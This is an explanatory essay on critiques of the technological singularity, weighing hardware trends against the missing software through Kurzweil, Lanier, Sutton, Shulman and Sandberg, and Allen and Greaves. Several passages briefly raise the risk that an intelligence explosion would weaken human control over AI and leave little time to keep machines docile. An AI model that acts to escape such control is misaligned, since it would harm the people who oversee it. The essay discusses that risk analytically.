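# Skeptical Critiques of the Technological Singularity and the Neglected Question of Software

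## What singularity forecasts claim, step by step

The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future after which self-improving machines would change the world faster than people could foresee or follow. Most people who expect it think it will come from an intelligence explosion, a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted the word in 1983, and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it.

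For decades, critics have complained that the debate over singularity forecasts focuses on faster computers and the society of the future, and neglects the software that would make a machine intelligent or let it improve itself. Whether this is fair depends on what the forecasters claim, and they make several claims at once.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever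 make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition when they quote him.

Good defines the machine as one that beats everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so its superiority at design follows from the definition. Good still needs to argue that someone can build such a machine and that each successor will be enough better than its predecessor to matter. He thought it more likely than not that the first one would arrive before 2000.

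### Three meanings of one word

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing three different ideas into "Singularity paste": accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction.

Kurzweil represents the accelerating-change view. In *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that each technology helps to make the next, so progress compounds. He estimated that the rate of major innovation doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The rate of change would remain finite, but it would become so high that people without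 technological enhancement would experience it as a break.

The limit to prediction is Vinge's idea. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, he said, had already run into "an opaque wall across the future": they had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, and now even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable. Yudkowsky put the difficulty down to intelligence, since predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as clever, and he illustrated it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, you must play as well as it does. (A weak player can still bet on who will win, so the wall may be less opaque than it looks.)

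Although these ideas support one another in modest form, their bold versions are contradictory. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 means predicting what happens after machines have overtaken us, which Vinge considered impossible. It also means assuming that progress keeps its old pace once machines do the inventing, which contradicts Good's argument. Kurzweil nevertheless drew on all three ideas. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he described machines redesigning themselves in faster and faster cycles, compared the result to the event horizon of a black hole, and gave the date as 2045.

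In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted the uses differently. His loose sense is ever more rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and his strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. Between them is what he called the core sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without any infinity. Hardly anyone defends the strict sense. The philosopher Toby Ord works with equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) he doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen; the equations would stop fitting before then. Of the three senses, the core sense is the one with premises a critic can attack.

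### Hardware, software and compute

Hardware is physical machinery such as chips, memory and the cables between them. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like the one children learn for long division. Two algorithms that do the same job on the same computer can differ enormously in how many steps they take. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million.

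Modern AI systems get their abilities through training, rather than from programmers writing them in line by line. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, give it examples or problems, and use an algorithm to change the numbers repeatedly towards settings that give better answers. This debate therefore uses "AI software" in a broad sense, to mean everything other than hardware that determines what a system can do, including code, algorithms, training methods and data. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) makes the same distinction, counting every improvement that does not come from compute as software.

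Software and hardware also improve on different timescales. Davidson and his coauthors estimate that the main delay in trying out new software is about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model. New chip factories take years to build.

### The six steps

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He kept the timing loose, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, because he wanted to test the reasoning rather than any particular date.

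His premises say little about where the machines' resources come from or what happens to everyone else. With those added, the forecast has six steps:

1. Compute keeps growing.
2. With the right software, enough compute yields human-level intelligence.
3. Systems of that kind can improve AI.
4. Each improvement brings the next one sooner.
5. No other input runs short.
6. The result transforms society.

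**Compute keeps growing.** This step has the longest record behind it. Vinge based his date, between 2005 and 2030, largely on steady hardware progress, and Kurzweil later calculated when machines would match the raw capacity of the brain. Recent growth has depended heavily on spending. The strongest recent statement of the whole forecast is Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others. The paper reports that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

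**Human-level intelligence.** Chalmers gave two reasons to think that software with human-level intelligence is possible. First, the brain is a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Neither argument explains how to write the software, and Chalmers granted that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date".

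**Improving AI.** Real systems lack the superiority at everything that Good's definition assumes, so the claim that they can improve AI needs a separate argument. Chalmers answered that whether AI can keep getting better depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. But a designer can probably keep improving a learning algorithm.

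The machine also does not have to equal people at everything. Chalmers showed that the argument still works if "intelligence" is replaced with a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that more of the ability makes a system better at creating systems that have it. This matters in 2026 because Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. They reason that this research is digital, that much of it has clear measures of success, and that the companies know it first-hand. Feedback in which AI helps to build better AI is called recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, and in that sense it has begun, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them.

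**Each improvement brings the next one sooner.** A feedback loop can run for ever without exploding. Chalmers called the crucial assumption a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it fails, a gain of 10 per cent in one generation might allow only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving for ever, but their total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

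If the thesis holds, speed adds to the effect. Suppose machine designers need two years of their own working time for each doubling of their speed. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the entire infinite series four years. As Chalmers said, physical limits would stop this process, though perhaps not before the machines had far surpassed human thought.

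Chan and colleagues base the present-day case on labour, since only thousands of people work on the most advanced systems. If AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as it does now, a single leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, who would then help build better and cheaper successors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a threshold for an explosion that is much higher than AI being useful in the laboratory. The threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that speeds up with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

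**No other input runs short.** Chalmers remarked that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of some resource, such as energy. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: compute for experiments, fresh data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months no matter how clever the researchers are.

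The difficulty of this step depends on the kind of explosion. A software intelligence explosion, driven by better software alone, has to get around all of these shortages with existing hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build more chip factories. These would take longer to start, but they could keep an explosion going when software alone could not.

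**Society changes.** Vinge wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives. Chan and colleagues, more cautiously, think an explosion could bring cures and new technologies forward by years or decades. It could also outpace society's ability to adapt and weaken both human control over AI and the checks that states and companies place on one another. But they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

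### Accepting some steps and rejecting others

The singularity involves several claims, and a person can accept some while rejecting others. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but called an intelligence explosion improbable. His main reason was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. He noted that systems that had learned to recognise speech had not improved their underlying learning algorithms; people had made those advances. He could therefore imagine humans "painfully" programming superhuman machines by themselves. Ten years later, AI does contribute to AI research, so his distinction holds up better than his example. A machine may do a large share of the research without making each advance arrive sooner than the last.

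Other combinations are just as coherent. Chalmers allowed for a system well below human level overall that could still improve itself, so an explosion could begin before step 2 was complete. Vinge imagined that machines might never learn to handle the design work that better hardware requires, and that the growth of compute would level off, leaving very powerful computers in which nothing ever "wakes up". People might also decline to take the technical steps, even if all of them are sound. Chalmers thought this was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. Vinge thought holding back was hopeless, because if one country did so, another would go ahead.

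The number of steps should temper confidence in either direction. If each of the six had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would have about a 26 per cent chance of holding together. The 80 per cent is invented, and the calculation understates the forecasters' case to the extent that other routes exist, such as Chalmers's narrow self-improver or the loops that run through chip-making. A critic needs only one failed step on each route, but has to say which step it is.

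Steps 2, 3 and 4 are about software. They cover what would make a machine intelligent, whether such a machine could improve AI, and whether the improvements would speed up. Step 1 is about hardware and step 6 is about society. Step 5 is mostly about supplies and time, although a shortage of data would also be a software problem. The critics complain that steps 2, 3 and 4 have received the least attention, even though an explosion depends on them most.

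## The complaint that the forecasts are about hardware and leave out software

Critics mean different things by this complaint. Some mean that forecasters point to the growth of computing power instead of explaining the software. Others mean that speculation about life extension and future society has crowded out the question of how a machine would improve itself. AI researchers object that people argue about the singularity without reading the existing technical work on self-improving programs.

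Each charge needs its own kind of evidence, since a forecaster could easily commit one of these faults without the others. To test the charge about hardware, a reader can check whether a forecast includes a premise about software and whether anything supports it. The charge of crowding out is about proportion, so testing it requires counting what the debaters write about. The researchers' grievance holds only if the work they point to exists and makes a difference to the argument.

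### Distraction and neglect

Walsh complained in passing that people had come to associate the singularity with life extension and with transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology. He thought this had "distracted debate" from whether machines will be able to improve their own intelligence exponentially fast. He also noted that the subject had received more debate outside mainstream AI research than within it, perhaps because many of its proponents came from outside. He made no count, so this is an insider's impression, which only a survey of the literature could confirm or refute.

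The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to a different distraction in *Singular Simplicity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wanted societies to stop dreaming about an almost magical transformation of human life and discuss the problems of technologies already under way. A shift in attention from immortality to self-improving software would have satisfied Walsh but not Nordmann.

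Nordmann's attack on extrapolation bears more directly on software, because in his examples forecasters extrapolated what they could measure and took the necessary scientific understanding for granted. In 2002 people could send 2 bits of information a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that the limit was the great concentration needed to send each bit. Easing that would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to physical events in the brain. He had the same objection to miniature blood-testing devices. They multiply the measurements that a laboratory can take from one drop, but doctors already have more data than they can use, and the science needed to interpret it does not improve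 at the same rate.

One reader objected, in a comment under the article, that Nordmann had missed the real question, which was whether we can muster "enough processing power to (somehow) generate a self-improving AI". The critics complain that the forecasts leave out the "somehow", which is the software.

In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists were aware of. He asked them to stop "rehashing well-trodden topics of the previous millennium". He had done some of the neglected work himself. His charge also applies to critics who say that nobody has worked on the software of self-improvement without checking whether anyone has.

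The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the leading research journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, responded to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel's keywords included self-modifying software and language acquisition, so at least some of the exchange was about how the software would work.

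### How Kurzweil got his dates

The complaint that the forecasts discuss hardware instead of explaining software is the oldest of the three and the easiest to check, because Kurzweil published his calculations. When his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999, a reviewer for The New York Review of Books called it "an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

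In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) started by estimating the brain's computing speed. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and that most of its calculation happens in the connections, at about 200 operations per second each. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, operations per second.

Next, to estimate what that computing power would cost, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. His points curved upwards on a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He extended the curve and predicted that $1,000 would buy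 the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the entire human race, which he put at 10 billion brains, by about 2049.

The predicted dates are not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Kurzweil's estimate were a thousand times too low, ten more doublings would make up the difference, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he halved the figure to 10¹⁶ and kept the date of 2023. The forecast is therefore fairly sturdy as a forecast about hardware.

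Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from similar reasoning, which the research group AI Impacts lays out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He predicted that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computation, up from a hundred billion when he wrote. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and a year's production would exceed the capacity of all human brains a billion times over. Every step concerns hardware or spending, so the numbers would be the same even if Kurzweil had expected the software to take ten years longer.

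He also offered a small mathematical model to explain why the curve rises. Let V be computing power per dollar, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Together, these assumptions mean that V grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster still, and the growth rate itself rises.

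In Kurzweil's model, W represents only knowledge of how to design and build computing devices. No symbol represents knowledge of how to make a computer intelligent. If Kurzweil had written only the model and the dates, the critics would be right about him.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, made the complaint in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), before Kurzweil had published that essay. He was responding to Kurzweil's books and to similar predictions by others. Lanier pointed out that if computers are going to design their own successors, somebody must first "write the software that gets the process going". He saw no evidence that people could. He thought believers avoided this problem by hoping that software would evolve by itself, as Darwin described for living things. Researchers had been trying to evolve programs for over a decade. Lanier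 had enjoyed taking part, but found that none of the work had improved software in general.

He wrote that the "Great Shame" of computer science was that programmers did not seem to write much better software as computers got much faster. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw two reasons to expect the problem to last.

One problem Lanier raised was what he called "brittleness." A program with one wrong character may not run at all, whereas a bridge with a slightly weak bolt only sags a little. As programs grow, they fill up with old code that nobody dares to change, and pieces written in different places for different purposes conflict, so someone has to find and fix each conflict. Planning ahead to spare future programmers this trouble is slow and expensive, so few people do it. Lanier thought faster processors made the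 problem worse because they led everyone to rush to the next version.

The other reason was that problems grow along with processors. Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later, on a hugely faster machine, he had to leave it running overnight. Part of the explanation is mathematical. At Lanier's rate of one doubling every year and a half, processors become about a hundred times faster in ten years. If the number of files also grows a hundredfold, a program whose work rises in step with the number of files will take as long as before. A program that has to compare every file with every other has ten thousand times as much to do, so it takes a hundred times as long. (His laptop also had a humbler problem. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections that read them, so data queued up like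 cars at a badly designed junction.)

Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined a neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples, growing until it had a moment of insight and improved its own slow-changing operating system. Lanier replied that in every case we know of, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

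None of this proves that intelligent software is impossible, and Lanier did not claim that it did. He asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature, and said that if there was anything to the forecasts, this was the most important question about the future of mankind. He saw no evidence of Moore's law outrunning these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

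Brittleness has turned out to matter less than he expected, at least for AI. It afflicts programs that people write line by line, but in a trained network, a small change to one of the millions of adjustable numbers usually changes the output only slightly. His point about the growth of problems is harder to dismiss. Walsh made it more generally, arguing that even computers whose speed grows exponentially cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty rises faster than exponentially. But Walsh added that much of the theory concerns the worst case, and that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice.

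### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil did address software, and he was annoyed that Lanier had described him as relying on a software "Deus ex Machina", a miracle that arrives in the last act. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He had said the same in his essay that January, which has a section on the software of intelligence and calls the subject more important than the hardware.

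Kurzweil imagined copying the brain, first by scanning a dead one in very thin slices and later, by about 2030, by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one to record every relevant connection. He did not think that engineers would have to understand a hundred trillion connections one by one. He told Lanier that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of information once the repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word. It must therefore specify a fairly simple set of processes, which start with a good deal of randomness and organise themselves as a child interacts with the world.

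Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, as evidence that the work had begun. A speech recogniser with Watts's models as its front end could pick out one speaker against background noise, which no automated system had managed before. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by 2031.

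Kurzweil also denied that software had stood still. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words and required a pause after each. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could follow continuous speech. But the newer program also ran on a far faster computer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the software. Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, had objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that machines were already getting smarter, and he described holding a conversation with a German speaker through a program that translated in real time.

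Kurzweil estimated that processor price-performance was doubling about every year, while software developers' productivity was doubling about every six years. He reported that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen people a year or more in the mid-1970s. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about 14-fold in 25 years, close to the 18-fold rise that doubling every six years would give.

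By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware doubles 24 times from 2001 to 2025, improving by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Software productivity doubles only four times over the same period, improving by a factor of 16. The hardware gain is therefore about a million times larger.

| | Doubling time | Doublings in 24 years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor price-performance | 1 year | 24 | about 17 million times |
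| Software productivity | 6 years | 4 | 16 times |

The table doesn't refute Kurzweil, because productivity here means how much programming a person gets done, which is a poor guide to how clever the finished program is. A single good idea might be worth more than any number of doublings, and if the brain's design really is simpler than Microsoft Word, a sixteenfold gain could be enough. But the table does show how much his forecast depends on hardware. Both rates are exponential, as he insisted, yet one produces a gain of 16 and the other a gain of 17 million. If software limits progress, the slower rate matters more, and he did not use it to calculate any of his dates.

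In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier had also questioned whether exponential trends predict anything, or whether people were playing connect-the-dots with milestones of their own choosing. Kurzweil answered that the more machines he plotted, the clearer the trend became. This is a good answer for the price of calculation, but he had no comparable chart for the understanding of intelligence. He did have charts of brain scanning, whose speed and cost-effectiveness he said were doubling every year, but better resolution is an improvement in the scanner and doesn't show that anyone understands intelligence better.

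A quarter of a century later, with four years left in his forecast, nobody has sent scanning robots through a living brain. The AI systems of 2026 came from a route that Kurzweil mentioned but treated as secondary, not from copying the brain region by region. In the 2001 essay he expected that people would train large neural networks to understand language, and that computers would be able to read by the second decade of the century. "We can then have our computers read all of the world's literature", he wrote, and developers began to train language models in much this way a few years after his date. He also told Lanier that such methods could make a system more complex without making it more brittle.

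### Scaruffi and the slowing of Moore's law

The cognitive scientist Piero Scaruffi repeated the charge in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018). He wrote that optimistic predictions depend on the speed and miniaturisation of computers and have little to do with software, and called this "mostly a hardware argument." He thought the history of failed predictions should make people suspicious, because those that proved too cautious were generally about hardware and those that proved too bold were generally about software. A forecaster who infers smart software from fast hardware is therefore relying on the better record of hardware forecasts to support a forecast about software.

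Scaruffi added that it was hard to name a program of his day that someone could not have written fifty years earlier in Fortran, one of the first programming languages. If nobody had, it was probably because the program would have cost too much or needed hardware that did not exist. This test is too strict. A general-purpose language can express any program, so by this standard software could never progress, however clever the ideas in it. His exception for missing hardware also concedes a good deal to the other side, because it allows that faster machines might make an old idea work.

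His remark in 2018 that we did not even have software that could write other software was more defensible then, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. His comparison with steam engines holds up better. James Watt's engines helped John Wilkinson make steel, which Watt used to make better engines. Loops in which machines help build better machines have existed since about 1776, and they accelerated for a while without runaway growth. People designed each improvement, and eventually a different invention, the electric motor, made the steam engine obsolete. The example does not show what would happen if machines did the designing, but it shows that such a loop can run for a century and remain ordinary industrial progress.

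Scaruffi also doubted that the hardware trend would last. In 2016 William Holt of Intel had said that the company would not go beyond chips with 7-nanometre features, and had warned that processors might get slower to save energy. Chipmakers have since gone beyond 7 nanometres, and Kurzweil never relied on Moore's law lasting. In his 2001 essay he predicted that it would "die a dignified death" by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and that another technology would take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Instead, the graphics processor came along, a chip originally developed for video games that does thousands of simple calculations at once. The seven most recent points on an updated version of his chart are all for Nvidia graphics processors.

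Kurzweil's dates for the hardware were too early, though not absurdly so. He predicted a supercomputer with the power of a human brain by 2010. The American machine Sequoia reached that level, a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, in 2012. Personal computers are further behind. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top-end card for games, went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 and does about 83 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision. That is about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, and Kurzweil predicted 400 times as much by 2023. However, AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, at which the card is several times faster, and his 2005 book gives a figure for the brain that is half as large. Allowing for both reduces the shortfall to a factor of a few dozen. Even a factor of 400 would mean a delay of under nine years at one doubling a year, or about seventeen at one doubling every two years.

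Higher spending made up for much of this. The biggest AI companies bought expensive hardware in enormous quantities instead of waiting for a brain's worth of computing to become cheap. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision used in training. Together they can do about 10²⁰, which is 5,000 times Kurzweil's figure for a brain. His calculation for 2045 allowed for a tenfold rise in spending by 2030, and that assumption has held up better than his price curve.

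The record supports him on one point that critics usually raise against him. He had said that powerful enough hardware would not be sufficient for general intelligence. Sequoia passed his hardware threshold in 2012, but this did not make it intelligent, and the American government used it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. For several years afterward, nobody knew what program to run on such a machine to get anything like general intelligence.

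### Sutton's bitter lesson

All the critics so far assume that hardware and software are separate problems, and that progress on one does little for the other. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method in which a program learns from rewards), drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that the two are closely connected. He wrote that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper.

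Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, such as a grandmaster's principles of chess or a linguist's rules of grammar. This helps and is satisfying. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a simple method that can use it overtakes one built on human knowledge. Sutton thought this had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and that researchers had not fully absorbed it because it is unpleasant to learn that one's insights were not what mattered.

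Sutton's second conclusion was that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetry in a program. He wrote that they should instead build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

If Sutton is right, the complaint about hardware is much weaker, because forecasters who watched the price of computation were watching what mattered most over the long run, even if they could not say how anyone would use it. In speech recognition, for example, engineers had the basic idea of a neural network for decades before it broke any records. Walsh quotes the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun's explanation that the networks "were not big enough". Bigger networks needed more data and faster chips. The missing ingredient in this case was hardware, the opposite of what Lanier would have guessed.

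But software still matters if Sutton is right, because a general method that improves with computation is itself software that someone had to invent. Most programs do not become cleverer on a faster machine. A spreadsheet from 1990 would run much faster today but do the same sums. Sutton identifies which kind of software succeeds, but not how long people will take to find the next method of that kind. His examples also suit his case. Two are games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and in speech and vision a program can check its answers against large sets of examples labelled by people.

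Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware makes AI perform better, and found the link "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many fields. Sandberg reported in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that software improvements often seemed to allow bigger jumps. Computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

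This disagreement is partly due to timing. Shulman and Sandberg spoke in 2010, before large neural networks had begun to outperform other methods at speech and vision, and Sutton wrote in 2019, after they had. Hardware had been accumulating all along, but its effect on AI depended on whether anyone had a method that could use it.

### If software is late, the change may be more abrupt

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) accepted that software might delay the singularity but denied that the delay would be reassuring. Anyone who thinks software is the obstacle will naturally expect the singularity to come later, and may also worry less about it.

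They started from an argument made by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, and Vinge. It holds that processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap within several decades, and that somebody will then probably develop human-level software within another two decades, so there will probably be human-level AI before 2060. In his summary of their talk, Sandberg wrote that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to working software. He thought the critics had a point, since having amazing hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to run an AI on it.

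If the critics are right, software progress depends on rare ideas and on experiments that have to be done in sequence, because researchers need the results of one to design the next. Hiring more people does not help much, since 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten. Software would advance slowly and unpredictably, while hardware kept improving as before and passed the level needed for human-level AI. By the time somebody found the right program, there would be far more computing power than it required, a surplus that Shulman and Sandberg called a hardware overhang.

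The longer software lags behind the hardware it needs, the more copies a project can run once the software is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-level program needs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, that a project has a fixed budget, and that the price of computation halves every two years. If the software is ready when the budget first covers the hardware, the project can run one copy. If the software arrives 20 years later, prices have halved ten times and the same budget covers 1,024 copies. At Kurzweil's rate of one halving a year, it would cover about a million.

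Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), stressed speed as well as numbers, because a program can move to a faster machine while a brain runs at a fixed rate. She reported that most AI researchers of the time suspected that software was the bottleneck. If so, enough hardware to run the first human-level programs at far more than human speed might already exist when those programs were written.

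Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early singularity that begins no faster than hardware grows, because the first human-level AI would use nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. Pessimists about software should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to see a coherent argument for a singularity that was both late and smooth. The sharp kind also seemed to him more dangerous, because few people would be prepared after decades of disappointment, the winner would gain a large advantage, and there would be little time to make the machines docile. He considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but questioned who would want to do it. He also considered speeding up the copying of human brains into computers, in the hope of an early singularity limited by hardware, but if the neuroscience stalled, surplus computing power would still accumulate.

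The argument is simple and, I would say, half right.

The argument is weakest for an early singularity, where it claims that the first human-level AI would leave no computing power to spare. Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has stretched its budget to train one already owns enough hardware to run many copies. This is why Chan and colleagues can expect a single company to run the equivalent of millions of researchers. An early singularity could therefore be abrupt too.

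The argument about late software assumes that the software arrives more or less complete, after a long period in which the extra hardware was of little use. If useful but imperfect AI comes first, companies will put their hardware to work as they buy it, and less of it will be spare each time the software improves. Sutton's general methods make this more likely, because they perform better as computation is added. Since about 2012 AI has developed more like this than like the sudden breakthrough that Sandberg feared. A new method that needed far less computation could still create a sudden overhang, because the chips bought for the old method would already be available.

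That possibility has reversed the original dispute. In 2000 Lanier asked the forecasters where the software would come from. Their successors now base their case on software. In its 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought observes that skeptics now often focus on hardware, and ask whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough to sustain an explosion. Forethought answers that a software intelligence explosion would not need new chips.

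## Whether intelligence can be built without first being understood

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Lanier's question in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They argued that the software would have to come from a science of the mind, which would take far longer to develop than Kurzweil allowed. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but disputed the date of 2045 and the assumption that understanding of the mind would advance as fast as computer chips.

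### Allen and Greaves's argument

The two men were writing for a magazine and did not number their premises. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as the hardware.
2. That software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from a design made from scratch.
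3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to be able to copy one by 2045.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to design an equivalent from scratch by 2045.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Kurzweil agreed with the first premise. The rest of the argument has to rule out three routes, which is harder than ruling out one. Suppose each route had an independent 20 per cent chance of success by 2045 (an invented figure). The chance that at least one worked would still be 49 per cent. Allen and Greaves therefore needed something that would hold back all three, and they proposed the complexity brake.

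The complexity brake is their claim that intelligence gets harder to understand as research advances. They wrote that studying most natural systems more deeply takes increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and they thought the brain was an extreme case. A memory chip contains billions of identical transistors, so anyone who understands one understands them all. But evolution and experience have refined each circuit in the brain separately, and scientists find more variation the closer they look. Neuroscience advances through slow laboratory work and occasional, unpredictable insights, some of which force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

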